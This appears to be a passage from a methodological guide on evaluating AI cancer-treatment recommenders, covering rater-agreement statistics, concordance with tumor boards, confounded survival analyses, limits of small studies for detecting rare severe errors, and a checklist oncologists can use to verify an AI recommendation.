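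The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It estimates the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from differences between raters and random noise. Several versions exist, including one for consistency and one for absolute agreement. Suppose one oncologist scores three answers 5, 4 and 3, and a stricter colleague scores them 4, 3 and 2. The consistency version ignores the constant gap and gives 1.0, while the absolute agreement version counts it and gives 0.67. Consistency is enough for ranking tools when the same people rate all of them. A service that sets a pass mark, such as an average of 4, needs absolute agreement, since the stricter oncologist would fail a tool that her colleague passes.

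Researchers also choose whether to report the reliability of a single rater or of a panel's average, which is higher because individual quirks partly cancel out. In *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams in Breast Cancer Treatment*, four oncologists in Bosnia and Herzegovina scored how well ChatGPT's plans for 91 patients matched those of a tumor board. From the same scores, the paper reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 for the panel's average and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31 for agreement between individual raters.

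Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, equals the consistency version of the intraclass correlation for the panel's average rating. An alpha of 0.86 for the panel corresponds to about 0.61 for a single rater. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to several raters and counts only identical scores as agreement. The oncologists evidently ranked the plans similarly but often gave them different scores. Reporting only the 0.86 would make the oncologists look far more interchangeable than they were.

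| Measure | When it fits | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any categories | Includes agreement by luck |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories such as safe and unsafe | Falls when one category is rare |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered categories | Depends on the weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any type of scale, missing scores | Depends on the chosen distance, and also falls when one category is rare |
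| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores from two or more raters | Has different versions for consistency and absolute agreement, and for one rater and an average |

Papers often describe these numbers in words, usually with labels that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. They called a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Papers don't always follow these labels. The Bosnian paper, for example, calls its kappa of 0.31 "moderate". Some papers give only the word. *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the reliability of three oncologists' scores as "strong" but gives no coefficient, so readers can't tell what "strong" means.

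### How far oncologists agree about AI advice

*Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* (Chen et al., 2023) reports an early measurement of rater agreement, from a test of the now outdated GPT-3.5. Three oncologists scored 104 answers about breast, prostate and lung cancer on five criteria. All three agreed on 322 of the 520 scores, or 62%.

That figure isn't comparable with agreement between two raters, because three people have more ways to differ. When two of the three agree and one dissents, one of the three possible pairs still matches. The average agreement between any two of these oncologists was therefore between 62% and 75%. Allegretto's *Are ChatGPT cancer treatment recommendations trustworthy?* reported that a majority vote settled the final scores.

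Agreement was similar on a harder task. In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) asked 13 doctors to read the records of 121 lung cancer patients and follow the US guideline's decision tree to a recommended treatment. The records were real clinical notes that averaged almost 55,000 characters and took about 46 minutes each to annotate. Two doctors independently annotated 11 of the records and chose the same treatment in seven (64%). Chance probably explains little of this agreement, because the dataset contained 48 different final treatments. The small sample is a larger problem, since seven out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 85%.

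Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, had oncologists label AI-style recommendations as errors or not, which is closer to a safety check. The researchers wrote 500 fictional lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug, and gave each case one of four labels:

- Supported: the evidence backs the drug, and the case contains the information needed to judge it.
- Partially Supported: the drug has a sound rationale, but something about the patient, such as frailty, calls for an oncologist's review.
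- Unsupported: the drug doesn't fit the mutation or the cancer.
- Insufficient Information: the case lacks a critical fact.

Two oncologists then labeled 50 of the cases without seeing the researchers' labels or each other's. One matched the researchers on all 50, and the other matched them on 34, giving a kappa of 0.553. The sample was deliberately difficult, since AI systems had disagreed on 30 of the cases.

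The second oncologist agreed on 19 of the 20 Unsupported cases, 8 of the 10 Partially Supported, 6 of the 10 Supported, and only 1 of the 10 with Insufficient Information. The published kappa implies that this oncologist used the Unsupported label 21 times. If the other three labels are merged into one, the oncologists agree on 47 of 50 cases and kappa rises to about 0.88. They usually agreed that a drug was wrong, but disagreed more often about when a reasonable drug needed a caveat. This result is weak evidence about rare errors, because 40% of the cases were Unsupported and the researchers had written those errors to be identifiable.

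Kappa needs context because it depends on how much agreement is expected by chance. These two oncologists agreed on 68% of labels with a kappa of 0.553, whereas the pair in the worked example agreed on 92% with a kappa of 0.29. The two oncologists' ratings were spread fairly evenly across the four labels, so their chance agreement was only about 28%.

A larger panel rated whole treatment plans. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*, tested GatorOnco, an LLM built at the University of Florida. For each of 79 patients, the researchers collected one plan from GatorOnco, one from a general-purpose model (Llama 3.1) and one from oncologists. Five oncologists scored the 237 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. Krippendorff's alpha differed by quality:

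| Quality | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.849 |
| Readability | 0.757 |
| Currency (follows the current guideline) | 0.679 |
| Safety | 0.645 |
| Correctness | 0.626 |

The oncologists agreed most about whether a plan was complete and easy to read, and least about whether it was safe and correct. Agreement on safety and correctness fell below Krippendorff's minimum even for tentative conclusions. These two values may also overstate agreement, because the Llama plans averaged 2.72 for safety, against 4.22 for both the GatorOnco and oncologist plans, and raters agree more easily on how plans compare when some are plainly weaker. A service choosing a good tool would want to know how far raters agree about safety among only the GatorOnco and oncologist plans, and that agreement was probably lower.

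Some treatment decisions are hard to agree on, so these numbers are easier to interpret alongside how often clinicians agree on the same decisions without AI. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* provides this comparison for 101 cases. ChatGPT-4 matched the tumor board in 76% of them (kappa 0.61), while an independent specialist matched it in 90% (kappa 0.72). The specialist's higher agreement suggests that ambiguous cases alone do not explain how often the model differed from the board.

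### Why oncologists disagree

Missing information was the most common identified cause of disagreement in OpenMTB-Audit, accounting for seven of the 16 disagreements. The first oncologist followed the written rule that a case had Insufficient Information if it lacked, for example, the patient's earlier treatments. The second accepted the molecular evidence that was available. Similarly, in one of the CancerGUIDE disagreements, a doctor had assumed things about the patient's history that the notes didn't state.

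Experienced clinicians fill such gaps all the time, usually correctly. But when reviewing AI output, a rater who silently supplies the missing fact may approve a recommendation that the tool had no basis for making. The AI's answer can also be vague. Chen and colleagues found that their oncologists tended to disagree when the chatbot listed several treatments without specifying which to combine.

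Disagreement can also arise when more than one treatment is defensible. Three OpenMTB-Audit cases concerned lung cancers with a rearranged ROS1 gene, which produces an abnormal protein that drives the tumor. The proposed drug, crizotinib, blocks that protein and is approved for these cancers. Newer drugs with the same target are better at reaching the brain, where this cancer often spreads. The oncologists split between Supported and Partially Supported, depending on whether they gave priority to the drug's approval or to whether it was the best choice.

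Neither label was a mistake, and the two oncologists may not have disagreed about the medicine, because "Supported" can mean either that evidence exists for the drug or that a specialist would choose it. A scoring sheet that asked about each separately would show whether they disagreed. If both answered that crizotinib was approved but not their first choice, the disagreement would disappear. If they still differed on whether they would choose it, that would be a real difference in clinical opinion. Ashrafi and colleagues suggest that future versions might score the evidence, the available information and the need for review separately.

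The oncologists disagreed on two more cases because they interpreted a rule differently. Both patients had an ECOG performance status of 3, meaning they spent more than half their waking hours in bed or a chair. The rule called for an oncologist's review before treating anyone this frail. One oncologist followed it, while the other considered how well patients tolerate the particular drug. According to Allegretto, differing interpretations of the guidelines may also explain some of the disagreement in Chen's study.

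Some disagreements come from plain errors. In CancerGUIDE, one doctor assigned the wrong cancer stage and corrected it after discussion. Nobody would have found the error without a second reader. It was the one known staging error in 22 annotations. At that rate, about five of the 110 records that only one doctor read would also contain a staging error, though a single event is a poor basis for an estimate.

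### When to resolve a disagreement

Raters should resolve errors and unstated assumptions. They can recheck the record, agree on a rule for missing facts and rescore the affected cases. Unell and colleagues did this in meetings and documented the decisions. Researchers should still calculate agreement from the original independent scores, because scores given after a discussion show only that the raters reached a compromise.

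Excluding disputed cases from a benchmark gives a clearer answer key, but it also removes difficult cases on which a tool needs testing. Two of the four CancerGUIDE disagreements concerned whether the patient's earlier care had followed the guideline, and the researchers left both records out of the benchmark. Agreement then rose from seven out of 11 records to seven out of nine.

The researchers describe the doctors' agreement as a realistic upper bound for LLM performance. This is reasonable for labels that come from one doctor, since even a perfect model will appear wrong whenever the label is wrong. It doesn't hold for labels that several doctors have discussed and corrected, because a good model could match those more often than any single doctor does. The bound also doesn't account for the poor results of the models they tested, the best of which matched the experts' treatment in only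 36% of cases.

When experts disagree over defensible treatments, the data should keep both choices. Ashrafi and colleagues kept all 16 disagreements for this reason. If they had forced a single label on each ROS1 case, a tool would have lost points for matching the other oncologist's choice. It would be fairer to accept both labels or to report the tool's agreement with each expert separately.

Safety flags need the most care because the usual ways of combining scores can erase them. In a panel of three, a majority vote discards a warning raised by only one rater, even if she correctly noticed a dangerous interaction that the others missed. In the worked example, the share of recommendations counted as unsafe is 2% if both oncologists must agree, 6% if the study uses either oncologist alone, and 10% if one flag is enough. A service choosing a tool should see this range. A third specialist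 can then examine the eight disputed recommendations and record whether the oncologist who raised the flag was overcautious or the other missed something.

### Machine graders

Expert ratings are expensive. The CancerGUIDE annotators cost $500 an hour, or almost $390 per record. Researchers therefore increasingly use software, either another LLM or a fixed set of rules, to grade AI answers, and have physicians check a sample of the grades. The software's agreement with physicians needs the same scrutiny as agreement between physicians.

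OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark uses an LLM to decide whether an answer meets criteria written by physicians. To check this grader, OpenAI had physicians judge answers against the same kind of criteria and compared their judgments with the LLM's. The design is sound because the physicians form their own opinions of the answers. It also lets researchers test whether the grader agrees with physicians as closely as physicians agree with each other. The gastrointestinal oncology study that called its raters' reliability strong also used an LLM judge, GPT-4-Turbo, and reported that its verdicts "strongly correlated" with the experts'. The study gave no figure for either claim.

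High overall agreement can hide a failure on one type of case. Ashrafi and colleagues tested eight setups of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, both from 2024, as auditors of the proposed drugs. One setup, which gave GPT-4o a checklist, identified 98% of the Unsupported drugs but none of the 60 Partially Supported ones, calling 31 of them Supported and 29 Unsupported. It still scored 90.1 out of 100 on the researchers' overall safety measure. Their own rule-based auditor, which recognized 93% of the Partially Supported drugs, scored only slightly higher, at 92.4.

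The rule-based auditor's rules and the benchmark's labels share a design, so the auditor's advantage isn't independent evidence. Its kappa against the benchmark was 0.833 on the 50 cases the oncologists labeled, but the researchers had refined the auditor after reviewing those cases.

In August 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues reported a much larger test of a rule-based grader in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. They gave nine LLMs 2,005 oncology decisions, most of them derived from US guidelines. A program compared each answer with the reference answer and graded it correct, partial or incorrect. The program used no LLM, so the same answer always received the same grade. Two oncologists then reviewed a sample. They agreed with the program on 228 of 245 judgments (93%), excluding five marked as unsure or left blank. Weighted kappa was 0.939 for one oncologist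 and 0.790 for the other.

The oncologists did not grade the answers blind, because each review packet included the program's verdict, scores and error labels along with the patient's details, the reference answer and the LLM's answer. They had to say whether they agreed with the verdict and, if not, what it should have been. The result therefore measures how often they objected to a grade they had already seen. They would probably have differed from the program more often if they had graded the answers on their own. Automation bias could affect this check just as it can affect a clinician's review of a treatment recommendation. The researchers estimated about two minutes per item, which left little time for an independent judgment.

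They argue that the oncologists could still object when a verdict misrepresented an answer, and the 17 objections show that they sometimes did. Judging the verdict instead of the medicine also had a practical purpose, since it let two oncologists cover 69 guideline areas, many of them outside their specialties. But it made them more dependent on the information in the packet.

The two oncologists agreed on 22 of the 25 items they both reviewed. On the other three, one accepted the program's "partial" and the other raised it to "correct". Weighted agreement was 94%, because a one-step difference on the three-category scale counts as half agreement. The resulting kappa was 0.757, lower than either oncologist's kappa with the program. This could be because the program is a good grader or because its visible verdict drew both oncologists toward it, but the study can't distinguish these explanations.

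The difference between "partial" and "correct" matters for the paper's main finding, that 42% of the items received no correct answer from any of the nine models. Zhang and colleagues defend this figure by pointing out that the oncologists endorsed all nine of the "incorrect" verdicts they reviewed. Nine is a small number, and the "partial" verdicts matter more. On 57% of the items that no model solved, all nine models received "partial", which one oncologist sometimes considered too harsh. If a lenient grader raised just one model's verdict to "correct", the item would no longer count as unsolved. Most of the partial answers scored so low on content that lenient grading would probably not change the overall result, but the 42% is less certain than 93% agreement suggests.

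A stronger check would be to have the oncologists grade a random half of the answers before seeing the program's verdict. The difference in agreement between the two halves would show how much seeing the verdict had influenced them.

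## What expert ratings can and cannot show about safety

Two oncologists who agree on every score can both be wrong. If neither has heard that a drug's maker has withdrawn it, both may approve an answer that recommends the drug. Agreement between raters, or reliability, therefore doesn't establish validity, which is whether the scores measure what they are meant to measure. Poor reliability does limit validity, because raters who contradict each other can't all be right.

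A service that concludes a tool is safe because oncologists rated it highly assumes that the raters recognized dangerous answers and that the study included enough cases for such answers to appear. It also assumes that the cases resemble its own patients and that neither the tool nor the guidelines have changed much since the study. To test the raters' judgment, researchers need to compare it with something, and most have used tumor board decisions.

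### What concordance measures

*Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* (2025), a review, puts the usual agreement between AI and tumor boards at 70% to 90%. *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, an article in ESMO Daily Reporter, the news service of the European Society for Medical Oncology, describes a study at the Basavatarakam Indo-American Cancer Hospital in Hyderabad, India. The hospital's board and ChatGPT (GPT-4 or GPT-5) assessed the same 106 cases, which covered 21 tumor sites. On the main clinical question, their answers agreed fully in 54.7% of cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. Full agreement scored two points and partial agreement one, and the average was 1.42 out of 2, or 71% of the maximum, which is at the low end of the review's range. Agreement was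 higher on the aim of treatment, such as cure or control (1.74), than on the choice of drugs (1.40).

The 71% measures agreement with the board, not accuracy. Among the partly concordant cases, assessors preferred ChatGPT's recommendation more often than the board's (19.8% to 13.2%). These figures add up to only 33%, so they are evidently shares of all 106 cases, or 21 cases and 14 cases. All 35 lost a point on the concordance score, including the 21 in which the AI's advice seemed better.

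Concordance constrains accuracy only loosely. Suppose each of 100 cases has one right answer, a board gets 90 right, and an AI matches the board on 70. If the board's ten errors are all among the 70 matches, the AI is right in only 60 cases. If the AI disagrees with the board on all ten and finds the right answer each time, it is right in 80 cases, with the same 70% concordance.

Boards also differ from each other. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Multidisciplinary tumour board* (2021) describes a study in which boards at 12 leading Japanese cancer centers recommended treatments for 50 simulated cases. Their recommendations matched a consensus recommendation only 62% of the time, and agreement was particularly low for tumors with poorly defined treatment options. An AI that disagrees with one board may therefore agree with another.

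The choice of cases and scoring method can change the result even more. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of software that recommends cancer treatments. Four of them, all from Germany, compared ChatGPT-3.5 with tumor boards on 10 or 20 breast cancer cases, and agreement ranged from 16% to 83%.

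BEACON, a study described in a clinical trial listing on TrialX, has a better design. Two independent boards for each of five cancer groups receive the same 100 synthetic cases as five LLMs. Researchers score every recommendation, human or AI, against the two boards' consensus and a set of guideline answers fixed in advance. Because two boards assess each case, the study can also show how often competent boards disagree, which makes an LLM's disagreements easier to interpret.

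### Agreement and survival in liver cancer

Survival seems a stronger test of a treatment recommendation than a board's opinion. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this test to recommendations for 13,614 Korean patients diagnosed with the most common type of liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. The researchers gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 each patient's registry data and the guidelines of the time, and asked for the single best treatment. They called a patient "matched" if a model chose the kind of treatment the patient had received. Between 27% and 33% of patients matched, depending on the model.

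The researchers then compared death rates, using hazard ratios adjusted for other recorded differences between patients. A ratio below 1 means matched patients died at a lower rate than mismatched ones.

| Stage | ChatGPT 4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (early) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B (intermediate) | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| C (advanced) | 1.65 | 1.59 | 1.48 |

No patient in the study received treatment because an LLM recommended it. Doctors chose the treatments, partly according to how fit each patient was, and fitter patients tend to live longer whatever treatment they get. Because of this confounding, the study does not show that doctors should follow LLMs in early liver cancer and ignore them in advanced disease.

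In stage A, ChatGPT 4o often recommended surgery for patients whose doctors had chosen a gentler treatment. The doctors had used chemoembolization, which blocks the tumor's blood supply and delivers chemotherapy into it, in 843 of these cases and had destroyed the tumor with heat in 839. Patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation were about three years older on average and had weaker livers than those whose treatment matched it. Many were probably poor candidates for surgery, so the matched group had better prospects before treatment began.

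In stage C, the difference was reversed. The models tended to recommend drugs that act throughout the body, or supportive care, while doctors often treated the liver tumor directly if the patient's liver still worked well. As a result, the matched patients were sicker. For ChatGPT 4o, the cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62.4% of matched patients, compared with 23.7% of mismatched patients. When the model recommended supportive care for a dying patient and the doctor gave it, the death counted against agreement with the model.

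An invented example shows that differences in patients' fitness alone can produce such a result. Suppose 100 fit and 100 frail patients have early liver cancer, and a model recommends surgery for all of them. Surgeons operate on 80 of the fit patients and 20 of the frail ones. Surgery has no effect on survival in this example, and 70% of fit patients and 30% of frail patients survive five years. Of the 100 patients whose treatment matched the model's advice, 62 survive, compared with 38 of the other 100. Following the advice appears to save lives, but the survival rates differ only because surgeons operated on more of the fit patients.

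Adjusting for recorded differences brought the ChatGPT 4o ratios closer to 1, from 0.63 to 0.74 in stage A and from 2.27 to 1.65 in stage C. Confounding would explain that shift, and probably part of what remains, since the registry lacked the tumor's exact position, other illnesses and the patient's wishes. Yang and colleagues also compared patients who had received the same treatment, and those whose treatment matched the LLM's recommendation did not consistently live longer. They acknowledge that the study can't establish cause and effect, but also write that LLM-aligned treatments "improved survival" in stage A.

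### Watson for Oncology

Researchers had found similar links between agreement and survival for Watson for Oncology, a pre-LLM IBM system that Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". In one stomach cancer study in Wu and colleagues' review, patients whose treatment agreed with Watson's advice survived 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others. Wu and colleagues warn of confounding in a similar colorectal cancer study, because advanced disease was associated with both lower agreement and shorter survival.

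The review covers 26 Watson studies and reports concordance of 23.2% to 95.83%, though one of its tables also lists 11.9% for a group of 42 stomach cancer patients. The best-known figures were high. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, a paper on how Watson affected oncologists' decisions, suggested that agreement with experts would reassure clinicians. It cited a comparison in which Watson agreed with an Indian tumor board on 93% of breast cancers and 96.4% of lung cancers.

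The 93% agreement rate includes every case in which the board's choice appeared in either of Watson's top two categories. In 62% of cases, the board's choice was in the "recommended" category. In a Chinese study of 1,301 breast cancer patients, agreement was 69.4% by the same method, but 25.1% when only "recommended" treatments counted. A tool that lists many options can score well by this method without identifying which one a patient should have.

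Disagreement was just as hard to interpret. In another Chinese study, of 1,977 breast cancer patients, Watson agreed with clinical practice 56% of the time. Clinicians attributed 48% of the disagreements to their own judgment and 33% to Watson departing from US guidelines. In 11% the treatment was unavailable in China, and in 8% Watson didn't offer the treatment they chose. Watson's departures from the guidelines may have been errors, but disagreements over unavailable treatments didn't reflect the quality of its medical reasoning.

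In July 2018, the medical news site STAT published *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*. Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) describes one example from the documents, in which Watson recommended that a man with severe bleeding receive a drug that can cause fatal hemorrhage. Morris (2018) noted in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients were harmed. The healthcare research firm Advisory Board (2018) reported Memorial Sloan Kettering's reply that it believed the unsafe advice came from system testing, not the care of real patients.

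These reports don't give an error rate, because they describe examples without saying how many recommendations IBM tested. They are consistent with the concordance studies, since a system can agree with a board in 93% of cases and give dangerous advice in some of the other 7%. In a concordance figure, recommending a drug that could kill a bleeding patient counts as one disagreement, and so does recommending a drug the local insurer won't pay for. Memorial Sloan Kettering argued, reasonably, that the episode showed the importance of testing, but the test has to record how dangerous each error is.

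### Checking advice against a genomic test

An outside criterion is evidence that comes from neither the AI nor the clinicians. Buonaiuto, Caltavituro and colleagues (2026) used a genomic test called Oncotype DX as one in *Analysis of Large Language Model Decision Making*. Their 844 patients had a common type of early breast cancer that is sensitive to hormones and lacks high levels of the HER2 protein. Such patients normally take hormone-blocking drugs after surgery, and the difficult question is whether to add chemotherapy. The test measures gene activity in the tumor and produces a recurrence score, which helps predict whether a patient will benefit from chemotherapy.

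The researchers compared clinicians' advice with GPT-4o's before and after the test result. The patients were 607 people in routine care at the University of Naples Federico II and 237 participants in PRO BONO, a study at several hospitals.

| | Naples, before test | Naples, after | PRO BONO, before test | PRO BONO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians advised chemotherapy | 58% | 24% | 54% | 28% |
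| GPT-4o advised chemotherapy | 38% | 24% | 43% | 25% |
| Clinicians and GPT-4o agreed | 68% | 93% | 70% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

Before the test, GPT-4o disagreed with the clinicians on 32% of the Naples patients, often by advising less chemotherapy than they did. An ordinary concordance study would have stopped there and counted those disagreements as GPT-4o's errors. After the test, the clinicians dropped chemotherapy for many patients. They changed their advice for 44% of the Naples patients, while GPT-4o changed its advice for 32%. Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors were therefore closer to what the clinicians eventually recommended.

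This doesn't show that GPT-4o had better judgment. In PRO BONO, it changed its advice slightly more often than the clinicians did (40% against 37%). A much cruder method, advising hormone-blocking drugs alone for everyone, would also have done well. It would have matched the clinicians' final advice for 76% of the Naples patients and 72% of those in PRO BONO, while the clinicians' own initial advice matched it for only 56% and 63%. But this method would have withheld chemotherapy from every patient who needed it.

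GPT-4o made some errors of this kind when the researchers asked it to predict the test results. Of 98 postmenopausal Naples patients with high recurrence scores, it put 37 in the lower range. These counts come from the paper's results, and its abstract gives different accuracy figures. Missing a high score matters more than a false alarm if the patient then goes without chemotherapy that might prevent a recurrence, but the agreement percentages in the table count both errors equally.

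The 93% agreement after the test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because once both sides had the score, they could reach the same answer by applying the same cutoff. The score is a prediction, and the researchers did not follow the patients' long-term outcomes. Still, the test showed that the clinicians' initial advice was a poor standard for judging the AI, which agreement among clinicians could not have revealed.

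The researchers also checked GPT-4o's answers for fabricated content. They found none in its reasoning at the decision points, but up to 28% of cases had at least one faulty reference, usually a paper on the right topic that didn't fit the context. Raters should score references separately from the advice, because the two can differ in quality.

### Why averages hide rare, severe errors

Two tools can have the same average rating even if one gives more dangerous answers. Suppose raters score 100 answers from each tool on a five-point scale. If the first tool gets 88 fives and 12 fours, and the second gets 97 fives and three ones for answers that could each kill a patient, both average 4.88.

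Reporting severe errors separately solves that problem, but a study may be too small to contain any. Suppose a tool makes a severe error in a share *p* of cases. The chance of seeing none in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation works well for the sample sizes that rating studies use.

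| Cases without a severe error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A tool that makes no severely wrong recommendations in 100 cases could still make them in routine use. If a cancer service used it for 2,000 treatment decisions a year, a 3% error rate would mean 60 severely wrong recommendations, and a 0.1% rate would mean two.

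Reviewing the 3,000 cases needed to rule out a rate above 0.1% would take a single rater 2,325 hours and cost about $1.2 million, based on CancerGUIDE's figures of 46.5 minutes a case and $500 an hour. A second rater for every case would double the cost. Judging a finished answer might be quicker, since the doctors in CancerGUIDE were working out treatments from long records.

The calculation also assumes that raters recognize every severe error. If they recognize only 60%, finding none in 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 5%, because the limit becomes 3 ÷ (100 × 0.6). If one severe error turns up in 3,000 cases, the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and the study would need more than 4,700 cases to bring it back to 0.1%.

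Researchers can search for dangerous errors more efficiently by choosing patients for whom such errors are likely, such as those with heart failure, active bleeding or a pending EGFR test. Fifty of these cases may reveal more of these errors than 500 routine ones. But they can't show how often the tool fails in ordinary practice, because the sample doesn't resemble the service's usual patients.

### How style and scale can inflate scores

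The way an answer is written can affect how experts rate its medical content. A long answer is more likely to include the point a rater is looking for, and a confident tone makes it harder to tell which claims need checking. Wu and colleagues warn that LLMs can produce plausible but clinically inaccurate answers, especially when information is incomplete. They describe a study of 138 soft tissue sarcoma cases in which experts rated ChatGPT-4o's agreement with the tumor board as substantial, although the model had invented information and departed from the board's advice on chemotherapy and the order of treatments.

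Ordinary ratings can't show how much style affects the scores, because longer answers may also be better. Researchers could separate style from quality by writing two versions of each recommendation with the same medical content, one short and plain, the other long and polished, and randomly assigning raters to one version. Any difference in average accuracy scores would come from style. Even a small effect could explain a narrow lead, such as GPT-5-Thinking's over the Split tumor board in the second group of cases.

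Scores that bunch near the top of the scale, as the Split study's grades for scans and tissue tests did, show a ceiling effect. Wu and colleagues' review includes three studies of head and neck cancer that scored LLMs from 1 to 5:

| Cases | Average scores |
|---|---|
| 20 | ChatGPT-3.5: 4.3; ChatGPT-4: 4.45 |
| 50 | ChatGPT-4: 4.5; Claude 3 Opus: 4.4 |
| 100 | ChatGPT-4: 4.65; ChatGPT-4o: 4.73 |

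A gap of 0.15 between ChatGPT-3.5 and its successor might mean that the newer model was hardly better, or that the cases were too easy to show the difference. Testing harder cases or counting specific errors would help distinguish the two.

### Tidy cases and outdated ratings

A rating applies only to the kind of information the tool received. Yang and colleagues started with 19,774 liver cancer patients and excluded 6,160 (31%), most of them because of missing laboratory results or too little follow-up. The LLMs then received the remaining patients' details as a table with a definition for every column. In Buonaiuto and colleagues' study, GPT-4o received each patient's age and tumor details but no information about other illnesses. It therefore could not identify a patient whose heart disease made chemotherapy too dangerous, and the study does not show whether it would have done so with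 a full record.

Incomplete records are common in practice. In one study of Oncoguide, a Dutch decision-support tool, researchers excluded 16.6% of cases because the records lacked enough clinical information. In a Chinese lung cancer study, Watson's recommendations matched the tumor board's less often when patients had no EGFR result. Wu and colleagues point out that a board can look up a missing fact or ask about it during the meeting, while these systems can use only the information they receive.

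Ratings also go out of date, sometimes without any change to the tool. After South Korea began to reimburse biologic drugs for metastatic colorectal cancer, doctors adopted them widely, but Watson continued to favor older chemotherapy. Its agreement with a Korean tumor board fell from 64.2% before the change to 20.3% afterwards. A hospital that relied on the first figure would have been using a tool whose advice no longer reflected normal care.

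LLMs change too. Yang and colleagues tested their models in the first week of March 2025 and published the results in January 2026. Those results apply only to the versions they used. The Hyderabad study gives one concordance figure for "GPT-4 or GPT-5", so a hospital can't tell how well either model did. Researchers should repeat a rating on the same cases when the model version or guideline edition changes.

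### What ratings do well

Expert ratings are still useful, because even a small rating study will usually expose a frequent fault. If a tool makes a particular mistake in 10% of cases, the mistake has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once in 50 cases. Raters still have to notice it, but they will usually have several chances.

Yang and colleagues' survival results can't show whether the LLMs' advice was good, but their analysis of the disagreements can show clinicians what to check. Doctors' choices depended most on the cancer's stage, then on platelet count and blood clotting, which reflect how well the liver works. All three LLMs gave more weight to the size and number of tumors and their spread into blood vessels. When an LLM recommends surgery, a liver specialist can therefore look at liver function first.

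Ratings are also good for comparing tools, because a strict rater or a difficult set of cases affects every tool in the study. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, a single-center study of 50 patients with bile duct cancers and 50 with liver cancer, found that LLMs differed markedly in how often they agreed with the tumor board. One of the German breast cancer studies in Wu and colleagues' review tested four models on the same 20 cases. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the board in 60% of them and Google's Bard in 20%, a gap that can justify choosing one tool over the other.

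Ratings can also give a service good reason to reject a tool. Suppose a service will accept severe errors in no more than 1% of recommendations, and raters find four in 100 randomly chosen cases. If the true rate were 1%, raters would find four or more less than 2% of the time. If they found none, the true rate could still be 3%, and the service would need about 300 cases without a severe error to rule out a rate above 1%.

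## Checking one AI recommendation before acting on it

Even if a tool makes severe errors in fewer than 1% of its recommendations, an oncologist can't tell whether a particular recommendation is one of them without checking it against the patient's record and current medical knowledge. The checklist below targets the kinds of errors that researchers have found in AI output, but it has not been validated.

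1. Note a provisional plan before reading the AI's advice.
2. Compare the facts the AI used with the record: stage, biomarkers, earlier treatments, organ function and fitness.
3. List what is missing.
4. Compare the advice with the current guideline and the drug's approval.
5. Open the cited sources and see whether they support the claim.
6. Check the dose, the interactions and the order of treatments.
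7. Classify any disagreement between the advice and the provisional plan.
8. Record the decision and the reason for it.

### Starting from a plan of one's own

The oncologist's provisional plan can be a single line, such as "EGFR result pending, don't start immunotherapy". Without a plan to compare against, she can only judge whether the AI's advice sounds reasonable, and wrong advice often sounds reasonable. If she writes the plan before reading the advice, she has to explain any difference between them, and she may also be less likely to adopt a wrong answer.

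The clinician's own plan has to come from the patient's record. If she bases it on an AI summary that gives the wrong stage, her plan and the AI's advice will agree and both will be wrong. Many clinicians are used to reading a summary first. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a trial of AI summaries on 62 charts. Before the trial began, half of the surgeons surveyed said they read a physician assistant's summary before opening the chart.

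### Comparing the facts with the record

An AI recommendation can follow logically from a wrong fact about the patient. *When AI joins the table*, a study of sarcoma tumor board cases, gives two examples. In one, the model reported a chromosome rearrangement when the record documented extra copies of the MDM2 gene, which point to a different kind of sarcoma. In the other, it assumed the patient had already had surgery and recommended postoperative radiotherapy, but the patient was still having treatment before surgery. Checking the pathology report and the treatment history would have caught both errors.

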